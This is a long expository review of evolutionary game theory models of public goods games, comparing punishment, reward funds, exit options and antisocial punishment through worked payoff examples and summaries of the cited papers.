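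Rewards return the money to the players, but they require much more of it than punishment does to achieve full cooperation. With an incentive of 0.5 per head, players earn 1.0 each under punishment but only about 0.44 under rewards, because more than half the population still defects under rewards. With an incentive of 0.7, players earn slightly more under rewards, about 0.9 compared with 0.8. Once the incentive reaches 1, everyone contributes and earns 1.5 under rewards, more than under any level of punishment. But each player must then pay 1.5 up front to receive 1 back later.

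Punishment is therefore the cheaper way to secure cooperation, though an authority that can collect large fees could make its members richer with rewards. If the authority refunds the money it doesn't need for punishing, most of this difference in income disappears, and a small penalty is enough to bring income close to its maximum.

### When people keep experimenting

The optional model relies on random shocks to restart cooperation, but it assumes that they are small and rare. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) studies a compulsory game in which players keep changing strategy at random. The population cannot settle at full cooperation or full defection, because some players are always switching away from the majority.

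In this model, contributors receive a share of their own contributions. With the usual values, this reduces the net cost of contributing from 1 to 0.4, and the two thresholds without random switching fall to 0.08 and 0.4. But according to the equation that Balabanova and colleagues derive, an incentive of 0.1, just above the lower threshold, sustains a mostly cooperative population only if players switch at random at a rate below about 0.003 per unit of time. At higher rates, nearly everyone defects, whatever the starting point. With an incentive of 0.2, the limit rises to about 0.08.

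These figures assume that the authority only punishes and that players make no errors in copying one another. Based on them, it seems reasonable to treat c/n as the minimum penalty for a population that rarely experiments, and to set the penalty well above it elsewhere. Balabanova and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a mixture of rewards and punishment did best when players made no mistakes. When mistakes were frequent, rewards alone did best, and punishment was the option to avoid.

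### Who founds the authority, and who pays

In the authority model, a player who refuses to pay the entrance fee can't take part, so second-order free-riding, or benefiting from enforcement without paying for it, is impossible. Sasaki and colleagues say in their 2012 paper that they simply assume a "Leviathan-like authority", after the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Their examples include guilds that delegated power to chosen agents, settlers who hired sheriffs, and commercial contracts, which people may decline to sign but must obey once they do.

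Each of these authorities can keep non-payers out. That is a strong requirement for a public good, since a clean atmosphere, for example, benefits even people who have paid nothing towards it. The model also assumes that somebody has already set up the authority, agreed on its rules and given it the power to collect fees. It explains how a small penalty can rescue cooperation once there is an authority to impose it, but not how that authority arises. Sasaki writes that the origin of such an order remains "entirely open".

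The fund in Sigmund and colleagues' model comes closer to an answer, because its founders are ordinary players who pay for it themselves. But a single payer is enough to start the fund, and Sigmund and colleagues don't specify how the players set it up. The fund also collapses as soon as a cooperator appears, unless failing to pay into it is an offence.

*Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) argues that this rule is circular. People regard non-payment as wrong because the fund punishes it, but the fund can punish it legitimately only if people already regard it as wrong. The paper's proposed way out relies on a common reasoning error. People who believe that wrongdoers get punished tend to infer that anyone who gets punished did wrong. The first punisher could therefore create the rule by publicly punishing an outcast whom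 nobody will defend, because onlookers would conclude that the outcast had broken a rule.

This is a conjecture about how people think, without payoffs or an experiment. It suggests how onlookers might come to accept a rule that nobody had agreed on. It doesn't explain how the first punisher recovers her costs, or why people who do better by not paying would go along with her.

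## Why rewarders can start where punishers cannot

The first rewarder spends little on rewards because she meets hardly anyone to reward, while the first punisher has to fine nearly everyone she meets. Suppose a peer rewarder pays 0.3 for each reward of 1 she gives to another contributor in her group after the game. In the running example, a peer punisher also pays 0.3 for each fine of 1. Among four defectors, the rewarder gives no rewards and ends with −0.4, the same as a cooperator, while a punisher ends with −1.6 because she pays for four fines.

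When everyone contributes, the costs are reversed, and the punisher pays nothing while the rewarder pays 1.2 in every game. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for two-player games. If a share y of the population defects, a punisher earns γy less than a cooperator and a rewarder earns γ(1 − y) less, where γ is the cost of one fine or one reward. Rewarding therefore costs little when almost everyone defects, but more as cooperation spreads. In groups of n, both differences are n − 1 times as large.

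### Why a lone peer rewarder still fails

A lone rewarder earns −0.4, still worse than the 0 that most defectors earn, because she can't reward herself and nobody else rewards her. If the population contains only defectors and peer rewarders, with rewarders making up a share w, a rewarder's advantage is −0.4 + 2.8w. Rewarders must therefore exceed about 14 per cent of the population to do better than defectors. That is less than the 31 per cent that peer punishers need, but still far from rare. On the networks in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, either defectors or rewarders similarly win depending on the starting mix.

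In *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) reduced the problem to two players who can each give the other a gift. A gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. The recipient can then send back a reward, which lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the giver's by 2. A player either gives or doesn't, and either rewards gifts or doesn't, so there are four strategies.

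If nobody gives, a player who is willing to reward gifts never has to, and she earns 0 like everyone else. Such players can become common by chance. Once they exceed half the population, players gain by giving, and givers spread. But players who accept gifts without rewarding them then earn the most, so rewards become rare and players no longer gain by giving. After enough random shocks, almost nobody gives or rewards. De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public Good Games with Incentives*, reach the same result for a simplified Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to give and the other whether to return part of the gift.

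### What reputation changes

The first rewarder can gain from her reputation. Suppose that players who normally don't give do give in a tenth of their encounters with a rewarder, because they know that she rewards gifts. A lone player who rewards gifts but never gives first then earns 0.2 per encounter on average, since she receives 3 and returns 1 in a tenth of her encounters. Any probability above zero of receiving such gifts is enough for her strategy to spread.

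A punisher needs a much stronger reputation than a rewarder. If imposing a fine also costs her 1, she pays that cost whenever her reputation fails to bring her a gift. Under the payoffs used by Sigmund and colleagues, a lone punisher who doesn't give first gains only if she receives a gift in more than a quarter of her encounters. A rewarder does better because she pays only after receiving a gift.

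Reputation doesn't make rewarding last, however. Players who give and reward replace those who only reward, then players who give without rewarding replace those who do both, and then giving stops. The shares of these strategies oscillate, and even their long-run averages never settle. The oscillations may grow or shrink depending on the starting mix, and random shocks can switch the population from one pattern to the other.

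With punishment, reputation instead produces two stable states, one in which everyone gives and punishes and one in which nobody does either. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak conclude that punishment promotes cooperation much better than rewards. That is reasonable with respect to stability, but rewards are better for escaping universal defection, because a weak reputation for rewarding, unlike one for punishing, makes defection unstable.

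The model assumes that givers seldom withhold gifts from players known not to reward them. If they withheld gifts in more than a third of encounters, the payoffs imply that rewarders would do better than non-rewarders even when everyone gives, and the cycle would end there. In *Replicator dynamics of reward & reputation in public goods games*, Hauert (2010) combined rewards and reputation in larger groups and found similar oscillations.

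### A fund that pays its own depositors

Sasaki and Unemi (2011), in *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*, showed that rewards can sustain cooperation in a very large population without reputation, repeated play, local interaction or competition between groups. Participation in their game is compulsory. A rewarder contributes c to the public good and also deposits c′ in a reward fund. The fund multiplies its deposits by r′ and divides the proceeds equally among the group's contributors, including those who deposited nothing, but not defectors.

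If i of the m contributors are rewarders, each contributor receives r′c′i/m. A lone rewarder among defectors is the only contributor, so she receives all of r′c′ and earns

rc/n − c + c′(r′ − 1).

She does better than the defectors if

c(1 − r/n) < c′(r′ − 1).

The left side is the net cost of contributing to the public good, and the right side is her profit from the fund. With n = 5, c = c′ = 1, r = 3 and r′ = 2, the cost is 0.4 and the profit is 1, so she earns 0.6 while nearly everyone else earns 0.

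Nor is there a threshold to pass. When all the contributors are rewarders, each gets back twice her deposit however many there are, so the advantage over defectors stays at 0.6. The table compares four ways of providing incentives in the self-returning game, with a fee of 0.7 and a fine of 1 per payer for the pool punisher:

| | Lone payoff among defectors | Payoff relative to a cooperator when everyone contributes | Share needed to outdo defectors |
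|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punisher | −1.6 | 0 | 31% |
| Pool punisher | −1.1 | −0.7 | 27.5% |
| Peer rewarder | −0.4 | −1.2 | 14% |
| Depositor in a reward fund | 0.6 | −0.6 | None |

The difference is even larger in a finite population. With M = 100 and s = 0.1 under the comparison rule, a lone depositor takes over a population of defectors with probability of about 0.056, more than five times the neutral value. A lone peer punisher's probability is 0.0025. With s = 1, the depositor's probability rises to about 0.44, while the punisher's falls to 2 × 10⁻¹².

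### How free-riders bring defection back

In a group of five rewarders, everyone earns 3. A cooperator who replaces one of them earns 3.6, because she keeps the deposit of 1 and loses only the 0.4 it would have returned to her. Cooperators therefore spread, and the fund empties.

Once the rewards are gone, defectors spread among the cooperators, as in the ordinary compulsory game. Rewarders can then invade again, so the three strategies follow one another in a cycle like the one the exit option produces. Sasaki and Unemi also discuss a simple sanction against cooperators who don't deposit, which leads the whole population to become rewarders.

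Without that sanction, rewarders gain on cooperators only while more than about 64 per cent of the population defects. Above that level, groups contain so few contributors that a depositor gets most of her deposit back. The rest point of the cycle has 64 per cent defectors, 21 per cent cooperators and 14 per cent rewarders, and everyone earns about 0.85 at that point.

Players earn more on wider cycles. On very wide ones, the population spends about three eighths of its time near full defection, three eighths near full cooperation and a quarter near full reward, which gives an average income of 1.5. The average income in the exit cycle is only σ.

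Second-order free-riders cause the same problem on grids, where players interact with their neighbours. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) describes cooperators who don't reward as fierce competitors of those who do. According to *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding* (2012), this free-riding begins almost as soon as rewarders can invade defectors, so steady rewards rarely eliminate defection. With adaptive rewards, rewarders can take over completely even when the multiplier on contributions is only 2.

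### How much depends on the fund's rules

The fund's rules do most of the work in starting cooperation, as changing them one at a time shows:

| Rule | Lone rewarder's payoff among defectors |
|---|---|
| Fund doubles deposits and pays all contributors | 0.6 |
| Fund returns deposits without multiplying them | −0.4 |
| Fund doubles deposits but pays defectors too | −1.0 |
| Fund pays a depositor nothing from her own deposit | −1.4 |

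The fund's multiplier must exceed 1.4 with a deposit of 1, 1.8 with a deposit of 0.5, and 5 with a deposit of 0.1. With a multiplier above 5, a player in a group of five would profit from depositing even if defectors shared the proceeds.

The last row of the table shows how the fund differs from ordinary rewards. A peer rewarder also excludes defectors, and her reward may be worth much more than it costs her, but she can't give it to herself. A depositor can benefit from her own deposit because she counts as one of the contributors she is rewarding. The objection De Silva and colleagues heard about shrinking groups in the optional game also applies here, since the first rewarder shares the proceeds with nobody.

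Sasaki and colleagues, in their 2015 paper, compare the fund to a matching fund for charity, in which an outside source adds extra money to what people give. With r′ = 2, the outsider adds 1 for every deposit, although contributing to the public good costs a player only 0.4. An outsider who can tell contributors from defectors could start cooperation more cheaply by paying each contributor slightly more than 0.4. The model explains how people come to pay into a matching fund that already exists.

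### From rewards to punishment

A reward fund doesn't last, but it can help establish a punishment fund that does. Sasaki and colleagues added pool punishers to the model with reward funds. They kept the parameters above and set σ = 1, with a fee of 0.1 for the punishment fund and a fine that rises by 0.16 for each group member who pays into it. Cooperators receive the same fine as defectors, but rewarders aren't fined.

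They also gave each pool punisher twice a cooperator's share of the reward fund, although she deposits nothing in it. The table gives the payoff of a single newcomer in a group with four residents:

| Newcomer | Among rewarders, who earn 3 | Among pool punishers, who earn 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | 4.57 | – |
| Rewarder | – | 1.22 |
| Cooperator | 3.60 | 1.36 |
| Defector | 2.40 | 1.76 |
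| Non-participant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Punishers spread among rewarders by collecting from the reward fund without paying into it. The fund disappears along with the rewarders, but by then punishers are common enough that their fines stop other strategies from spreading. Punishers earn only slightly more than a defector would, 1.9 compared with 1.76.

In the main compulsory simulation, the population began with 40 per cent cooperators, 30 per cent rewarders, just under 30 per cent defectors and 0.01 per cent punishers. The three common strategies cycled for a while. Punishers slowly increased, their fines reduced the cooperators, and eventually only punishers remained. Punishers also took over in further runs where they started at 0.001 per cent and cooperators and rewarders each started at between 10 and 50 per cent.

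Rewarders were already common at the start of these compulsory runs. The payoffs suggest that they could also become common in a population of almost all defectors, because they earn 0.6 more than the defectors they invade. Among rewarders, a rare punisher then earns 1.57 more than the residents, while a rare cooperator earns only 0.6 more, so punishers can take over before free-riders bring back defection.

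For the optional game, Sasaki and colleagues started rewarders and punishers at 0.01 per cent each, with 40 per cent cooperators and about 30 per cent each of defectors and non-participants. The population first cycled through cooperation, defection and non-participation. Rewarders then replaced the non-participants and took over almost the whole population, and punishers later replaced the rewarders. Other runs started both at 0.001 per cent and had the same final result.

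Rewarders' entry into the optional cycle is another case of Simpson's paradox. In any group with other contributors and no other depositors, a rewarder earns less than the cooperators because only she has paid the deposit. But she is often the only contributor in her group, and then she keeps everything the fund pays out. At the rest point of the exit cycle, her average payoff is about 0.13 higher than everyone else's.

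Without the reward fund, pool punishers need a large initial share of the population to spread in the optional game. Sasaki and colleagues ran one simulation that began with 25 per cent cooperators, 25 per cent defectors and 25.97 per cent punishers, and the punishers died out. When the punishers started at 25.98 per cent, they took over.

This result depends on the double share. If punishers received the same share as cooperators, a rare punisher would earn 0.1 less than a cooperator because of her fee, and would never spread. Her share must be roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times a cooperator's, depending on the width of the cycle. The model explains where the money for punishers comes from, but not why rewarders would agree to a rule that lets punishers displace them.

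The fines on cooperators are essential too. When Sasaki and colleagues removed them, punishers increased only temporarily. In the compulsory game, the population then kept moving between cooperators, defectors, rewarders and punishers. In the optional game, it moved through all five strategies but spent long periods with almost no one participating.

If the public good has diminishing returns, the cycle between cooperators, defectors and rewarders settles into a mixture of the three, while increasing returns make its swings grow. Punishers can still take over in both cases if their share of the rewards is large enough. Sasaki and colleagues compare the temporary reward fund to subsidies for cleaner cars that expire once the cars have become popular.

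*Incentives and Opportunism* finds a similar role for rewards in a different model, in which players cooperate except when they can get away with defecting. The population ends up punishing defectors, and rewarding never becomes universal. But rewards can help cooperation emerge, especially when players know little about one another.

### When cooperation can outlast the fund

If the public good requires a minimum number of contributors, the fund may not need punishers to complete the shift to cooperation. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, studied a compulsory game in which everyone receives a benefit of 1 if at least k players contribute and 1 − p otherwise, where p is the loss from collective failure.

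A lone contributor gains nothing from her own contribution unless it completes the minimum needed to produce the public good. A rewarder can therefore invade defectors if her profit from the reward fund exceeds her contribution to the public good. This condition is c′(r′ − 1) > c, where c is the contribution, c′ is the amount she puts into the fund, and r′ is the fund's multiplier. Sasaki and Uchida used groups of five with c = c′ = 0.1 and r′ = 2.5, which gives a profit of 0.15, more than the contribution of 0.1.

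Suppose that all five players must contribute and that each loses half the benefit if anyone doesn't (p = 0.5). Without a fund, cooperation spreads only if about 67 per cent of the population already contributes. With the fund, rare rewarders can spread and replace the defectors. Cooperators then replace the rewarders, because each saves 0.05 by not depositing. This time, defectors can't replace the cooperators, because a player who stops contributing saves 0.1 but loses 0.5. Everyone therefore continues to contribute after the fund has gone.

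If only three contributors are needed and p is still 0.5, the population settles at about 76 per cent cooperators and 24 per cent defectors. Cooperation outlasts the fund only if p exceeds about 0.27 in this case, or 0.1 when all five must contribute. Below these values, the population keeps cycling or approaches full defection, full reward and full cooperation in turn.

Second-order free-riding is useful here because it removes the cost of rewards once the public good can sustain itself. It is harmful in the linear game, where a player in a group of cooperators always gains by defecting.

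Rewards can also support contributions that achieve nothing. When p = 0, everyone receives the full benefit whatever they do, but the strategies still cycle because contributing entitles a player to a share of the reward fund. A reward fund could therefore spread a pointless ritual that few people practise at first, as long as someone supplied the extra money, whereas punishment can only maintain a ritual that is already common.

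### Rewarders and punishers in one population

Sasaki and colleagues assumed that rewards would favour punishers. Nguyen and colleagues instead let peer punishers and peer rewarders compete with cooperators and defectors in a two-player prisoner's dilemma without a shared fund. In a very large, well-mixed population, the four strategies can't coexist at a rest point, because punishers earn as much as cooperators only if nobody defects, while rewarders do so only if everybody defects.

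An outside institution can change this by paying the players who provide incentives. When everyone contributes, any extra payment gives punishers a higher payoff than cooperators, while rewarders need a payment larger than the whole cost of their rewards. Among defectors, a rewarder needs a smaller subsidy than a punisher. With the payoffs from the paper's simulations and a cost of 0.6 per fine or reward, a lone rewarder in a well-mixed population needs a subsidy of more than 1 per encounter, and a lone punisher needs more than 1.6.

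Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing with four neighbours. Fining or rewarding a neighbour cost a player 0.6, and the institution could add 1 per encounter to the payoffs of the player types it chose. When each fine or reward changed the neighbour's payoff by 0.4 or 1, cooperation collapsed whichever types the institution paid. When it changed the payoff by 3, more cooperation survived, especially if the institution paid punishers. Paying ordinary cooperators didn't help, and adding them to the recipients lowered cooperation.

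In these simulations, peer punishment increased cooperation more than peer rewards did, but rewards increased total income more. A fine leaves both players poorer, whereas a reward that is worth more than it costs adds to their combined income. However, every simulation began with the four strategies equally common, so the punishers never had to spread when they were rare.

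## When the exit option fails to let punishers in

Punishers enter the optional game by a roundabout route. Non-participants first displace the defectors, and a few contributors then do better than the non-participants. If either step fails, punishers stay out, however well their fines would work once they were common. Boyd and Mathew, two anthropologists who commented on the 2007 model when it appeared, identified three assumptions behind these steps:

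- people who stay out get nothing from the public good
- staying out pays better than playing among defectors
- a small group produces as much per head as a large one

They accepted the model as the first convincing account of how punishment could start, but only for joint efforts that meet all three conditions. The calculations below drop one assumption at a time and otherwise keep the running example's values: n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1.

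### When outsiders share the benefit

Boyd and Mathew compare cattle raids with defense against an invading army. Raiders can keep the cattle for themselves, so people who stayed home get nothing, but driving off an army protects the whole village, including people who didn't fight. Much political action is like defense, since a successful protest movement changes the law for everybody.

Suppose that two of the five sampled players contribute and three don't participate, but all five benefit from the pot. It grows from 2 to 6 and gives each player 1.2. After subtracting the 1 they put in, the contributors earn 0.2 each. The three non-participants get the 1.2 on top of their usual 1, for a total of 2.2. Non-participants in other groups earn 1, so the contributors do worse than everyone else and can't spread. Two contributors would each earn more than 1 only if r were above 5, and then there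 would be no dilemma.

Staying at home is now a more profitable way to free-ride. When four players contribute, the fifth earns 2 if she joins them and 3.4 if she doesn't. Punishers could change that by fining people who stay at home, but a lone punisher would then have to fine everyone else in her group, which was the original problem. In this version, non-participants still displace defectors, but no other strategy can then replace them.

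Even if outsiders get nothing, free-riders may still join the group. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated people who checked the members' reputations before deciding whether to join a group. When membership was open to anyone, cooperation didn't last, even though people were free to stay out, but it did last when a candidate needed the consent of every member.

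### When free-riders lose nothing by taking part

The second assumption holds if free-riders give something up by joining. Boyd and Mathew's example is a village where people can hunt or tend their gardens. Hadza hunters in Tanzania sometimes eat small kills before returning to camp, so anyone who wants a share of such a kill has to go along and leave the garden for the day. If nobody in the party makes an effort, its members come home with nothing and do worse than those who stayed in their gardens.

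In many small societies, though, hunters bring their kills back to camp, so a free-rider can spend the day in her garden and scrounge some meat in the evening. She does at least as well as someone who stays out altogether.

In the model, defectors now earn the garden income of 1 on top of whatever they get from the pot. In a population of defectors, everyone therefore earns 1, the same as a non-participant. Before this change, a single non-participant was certain to take over such a population if players always copied the better earner. Now she takes over only by drift, with probability 1/M.

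For M = 100, balancing entries and exits as before implies that the population consists of defectors 66 per cent of the time and punishers 33 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for punishers in the original game. A population of defectors lasts about a hundred times as long as in that game. When it gives way to non-participants, punishers come next only half the time. Otherwise cooperators take over, and defectors soon replace them.

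The assumption fails if free-riders earn even slightly more than people who stay out. Under this copying rule, non-participants then can't displace free-riders, and the population defects permanently.

### When small groups achieve little

Contributors returning from non-participation start in very small groups. In the standard model, this doesn't lower their earnings, since two contributors earn 2 each, just as five do. Boyd and Mathew think this assumption is roughly right for sharing food as insurance against a bad day, and experimenters usually set up the game this way. But it is wrong for warfare, hunting large game, and building forts, roads and irrigation works. For example, the villagers of Lamalera in Indonesia hunt whales together, which two of them could hardly do alone.

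Suppose the multiplier is 1.8 for two contributors, 2.2 for three, 2.6 for four and 3 for five. A full group earns as much as before, and a player in it still gains by defecting. But two contributors now earn 0.8 each, less than the 1 they would get by staying out, while three earn 1.2 each. In a very large population without defectors, contributors do better than non-participants only if they make up more than about 27 per cent of the population. Punishers and cooperators both face this threshold, so a population can get stuck in non-participation, just as it can in defection.

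The model explains punishment least well in large-group tasks of this kind. Boyd and Mathew regard this as a serious gap because the ability to organise large groups for such tasks distinguishes human cooperation from that of other mammals.

*Increasing returns to scale* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the same feature. In its example, hunters surround their prey. If each hunter can cover a length l, k hunters can enclose a circle with circumference kl and area k²l²/4π, so doubling the number of hunters quadruples the area. The paper's analysis and simulations show that if returns rise steeply enough, punishers dominate and resist cooperators who don't punish.

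The two conclusions are compatible, because steep returns discourage free-riding in a full group but leave a group that is still forming with little to share. If k hunters catch 0.6k², a group of five again has 15 to share. A hunter in that group who stops contributing saves 1 but loses 1.08 from her share of the catch, so she has no reason to free-ride. But a group of only two hunters catches 2.4, which leaves each with 0.2 after subtracting her contribution. With an exit payoff of 1, contributors would have to make up about 56 per cent of the population before they did better than people who stayed out.

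### When leaving affects those who stay

In the standard model, non-participants neither help nor harm the people who play. Song and colleagues dropped this assumption by having each non-participant in the sampled group add an amount h, which can be negative, to the pot that the participants share. For example, a patient who turns to private medicine shortens the queue for everyone else, and an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group takes her expertise with her.

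They used the payoffs of the 2007 model and the comparison rule with s = 1. The table gives the long-run outcomes they report for r = 3:

| Effect of each non-participant on the pot | Exit payoff σ = 1 | Exit payoff σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Punishers 86% | Punishers 86% |
| Adds 1 | Punishers 88% | Defectors 100% |
| Removes 1 | Non-participants 85%, punishers 13% | Punishers still prevail |

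When non-participants harm the pot, the effect is much like that of economies of scale. Suppose two contributors return while the other three in their group stay out. Their pot of 6 shrinks to 3, and each ends with 0.5, less than the 1 they would earn by staying out. Three contributors would earn 1.33 each, because only two people would be harming the pot. With M = 100, a single punisher then has a probability of about 0.0015 of taking over a population of non-participants, compared with 0.13 when non-participants have no effect on the pot. Punishers last just as long once they take over, but they take over much less often.

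If the exit payoff is only 0.5, the same pair earns exactly as much as people who stay out, and larger groups earn more. The probability of entry then falls only from 0.16 to 0.05, and the cycle continues.

The helpful case is more surprising, since a bigger pot seems good for everyone. The trouble is that defectors share in it too. With σ = 0.5, the first person to leave a population of defectors still gains, because she earns 0.5 and they earn almost nothing. But each person who leaves adds to what the remaining defectors receive:

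| Players who have left a group of five defectors | Each remaining defector earns | Each person who left earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.5 |

Once about 36 per cent of a large population stays out, defecting earns as much as leaving, so players stop leaving. Cooperators can't return at that point, because contributing earns more than defecting only once about 46 per cent of players stay out. The extra money in the pot doesn't change this threshold, since cooperators and defectors share it equally. With σ = 1, players keep leaving until about 66 per cent are out, so cooperators can return and the cycle continues.

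The reported 100 per cent for defectors depends on exploration being very rare. In a population of 100, chance eventually eliminates either the defectors or the non-participants from a mixture of the two, and the non-participants are far more likely to disappear. If exploration were more frequent, the population would usually be about two thirds defectors and one third non-participants, judging by the payoffs. Punishers would be no better off, because they would have to fine all those defectors.

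A helpful effect thus lowers the r that punishers need to dominate but raises the σ they need. With σ = 1, they dominate once r reaches about 1.4 if leaving helps the pot, 2 if it has no effect, and more than 3 if it does harm. But with r = 3 and the helpful effect at its strongest, they dominate only if σ is above about 0.6. When leaving does harm, they can dominate even with σ as low as about −0.3, because the defectors left behind are even worse off.

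Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 random sets of parameters. When the exit payoff was negative, defectors took over in the vast majority of them, whatever effect non-participants had on the pot. When it was positive, the results split between populations with many punishers and populations with hardly any. Their results suggest that when leaving makes things easier for those who stay, an exit option will encourage people to enforce a norm only if those who leave are well off outside.

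### Exit combined with competition between groups

In all these models, players come from a single population. Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, asked what an exit option does when groups also compete. They simulated 128 groups of 20 to 120 members, who mostly imitated people in their own group. Occasionally two groups met and one took over the other, and the group with more contributors was more likely to win. One group began with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors.

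In groups of 80 or more, the exit option increased cooperation if the exit payoff was between 0.8 and 1.0, and cooperation was highest at 0.95. At 1.05, cooperation fell far below the level in the compulsory version. In groups of 60 or fewer, the exit option didn't help at any payoff and tended to reduce cooperation.

The exit option helps at these payoffs even though they fail two of Boyd and Mathew's three conditions. First, the best exit payoff is below what people get from mutual defection, since a member of a group of defectors earns 1 in this model. Second, contributors gain little when most of their group stays out. A contributor earns 0.8 plus half the fraction of the group that contributes, so with an exit payoff of 0.95 she does better than non-participants only if more than 30 per cent of her group contributes.

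The exit option helps punishers in a different way, by giving the defectors they fine somewhere to go. If every contributor in a group punishes, a defector earns 1 minus 0.3 times the fraction of punishers. At an exit payoff of 0.95, she gains by leaving once punishers make up more than a sixth of the group, and each defector who leaves saves the punishers money. At 1.05, by contrast, people gain by leaving even a group in which nobody punishes. Contributors must then make up half the group to match the exit payoff.

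Shin and colleagues therefore show that exit can support punishers who are already established. They do not show how the first punisher among defectors begins to spread, because their simulation starts with a whole group of punishers and relies on competition between groups to spread them from there.

### Letting everyone punish

In the 2007 model, contributors can fine defectors, but nobody else can fine anyone. People sometimes pay to punish contributors, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed the restriction in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. In their model, a player's strategy specifies whether she contributes, defects or stays out, and whether she punishes people who chose each of these three actions. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies.

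They calculated the long-run outcome for 100,000 random sets of parameters. On average, players contributed 34 per cent of the time when nobody could punish, and 87 per cent when only contributors could punish and only defectors could be punished. Allowing all 24 strategies brought the average back down to 34 per cent, and players contributed more than half the time in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Eight of the 24 strategies involve contributing, so players who copied one another at random would contribute 33 per cent of the time.

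Punishment was still common. Players used strategies that punished contributors about 40 per cent of the time, those that punished defectors 41 per cent, and those that punished non-participants 37 per cent. But every type could now protect itself by punishing the type that would otherwise replace it.

In a population of non-participants who punish contributors, two contributors in a group with three non-participants each earn 2 from the game but lose 3 to three fines of 1, ending at −1. The non-participants in that group each lose 0.6 by imposing the fines, but nearly all the others in the population still earn 1. Contributors therefore do worse than non-participants, and the population cannot return from non-participation to cooperation.

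Defectors can block the exit option in the same way, by punishing non-participation. A single non-participant in a group with four such defectors earns 1, pays four fines and ends with −3. The four defectors end with −0.3 each and defectors elsewhere earn 0, so nobody has a reason to copy the non-participant.

Neither kind of punisher pays anything until a challenger appears. They spread for the same reason as punishers of defectors do in the original model. A short calculation shows how much each of them matters. It uses the three strategies that never punish, adds one protective strategy at a time, and assumes as before that M = 100 and players always copy a better earner:

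| Who can protect themselves by punishing | Contributors who punish defectors | Defectors who punish non-participants | Non-participants who punish contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 94% | – | – |
| Contributors and defectors | 49% | 49% | – |
| Contributors and non-participants | 49% | – | 49% |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each protected population lasts about a hundred waits before drift replaces it with one that behaves the same way but doesn't punish. The cycle then moves to the next protected population. With all three present, contributors prevail a third of the time, close to the 34 per cent that Rand and Nowak found with the full set.

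They conclude that punishment is mostly a self-interested way of keeping competitors out and has no special connection with cooperation. Everyone would gain if all types gave it up, but any type that did so alone would lose its protection. Cooperation did even worse in the compulsory version of their model, where selection never favoured it over defection and defectors who punish contributors were always the most common type.

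### Why mild fines favour contributors

Cooperation survived in some of Rand and Nowak's calculations. Where players contributed more than 65 per cent of the time, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all cases. Effective punishment was therefore bad for cooperation, the opposite of what one would expect from the models with only one kind of punisher.

The running example suggests a reason. As before, four punishers can deter a defector with fines of only about 0.1 each. To deter the first non-participant in a group with four defectors, each defector must fine her more than 0.25, because she gains 1 by leaving. To deter a pair of contributors in a group with three non-participants, each non-participant must fine each contributor more than 0.33, because each contributor gains 1.

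With fines between 0.1 and 0.25, therefore, only contributors can protect themselves, while with fines above 0.33 all three types can. A higher multiplier r widens the difference by making defection less tempting and returning from non-participation more attractive. This agrees with Rand and Nowak's finding that a higher r increases cooperation and reduces antisocial punishment.

### Leaving non-participants alone

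It seems strange that someone who avoids a joint hunt would later seek out the hunters and punish them at a personal loss. Rand and Nowak acknowledge this, but point out that non-participants who punish participants outcompete those who don't. The question is then whether the rules of the game should allow such punishment.

García and Traulsen, who first raised this objection in 2012, argue that people who stay out of a hunt can't see who contributed and so can't punish on that basis. If non-participants can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain. One is to stay out. The other eight are four ways of contributing and four of defecting, which differ in whether they punish contributors and whether they punish defectors, so defectors can still punish contributors. Under strong selection, contributing is as common with these nine strategies as with the original four, but it collapses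 with all 24.

Antisocial punishment by defectors does little damage here because it targets contributors, who would not invade a population of defectors anyway. Non-participants do invade it, and defectors can't fine them. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) likewise concludes from this result that the harm comes from the possibility of punishing non-participants rather than from their presence.

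The table above suggests that it matters both that non-participants can't punish and that they can't be punished. If just one of these holds, contributors who punish defectors prevail only about half the time. The first assumption is easier to defend, because people who stayed at home may well not know who worked hard on the hunt, whereas the hunters know who stayed at home. García and Traulsen accept that whether anyone can punish non-participants depends on the situation the game represents.

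### Reputation as a partial substitute

Podder and colleagues kept every kind of punishment and added reputations. In their model, a group plays several rounds before it breaks up, and everybody learns what each member did. Contributors always get a good reputation, while the social norm determines whether defectors and non-participants get an intermediate or a bad one. Players can then base their action on the average reputation of the others in their group, for instance by contributing if it is good and staying out otherwise.

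Without reputation or punishment, players contributed about 20 per cent of the time and stayed out about half the time. Allowing all kinds of punishment lowered contributions, whereas in Rand and Nowak's calculations the average had stayed the same. Reputation alone raised contributions to about 40 per cent under the norm that judged defectors more harshly than non-participants. With reputation and punishment together, cooperation was high under every norm except the one that judged non-participants more harshly than defectors. Antisocial punishment almost vanished, and contributors needed to punish much less.

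A norm that condemns staying out more than free-riding discourages the players who displace defectors, so it makes sense that it fails. The rest of the result is less directly comparable with the earlier models because groups meet repeatedly, which lets players react to what others did, and everyone receives accurate information without giving up any payoff. A rare contributor in this model therefore has several advantages that a lone punisher in a single game lacks.

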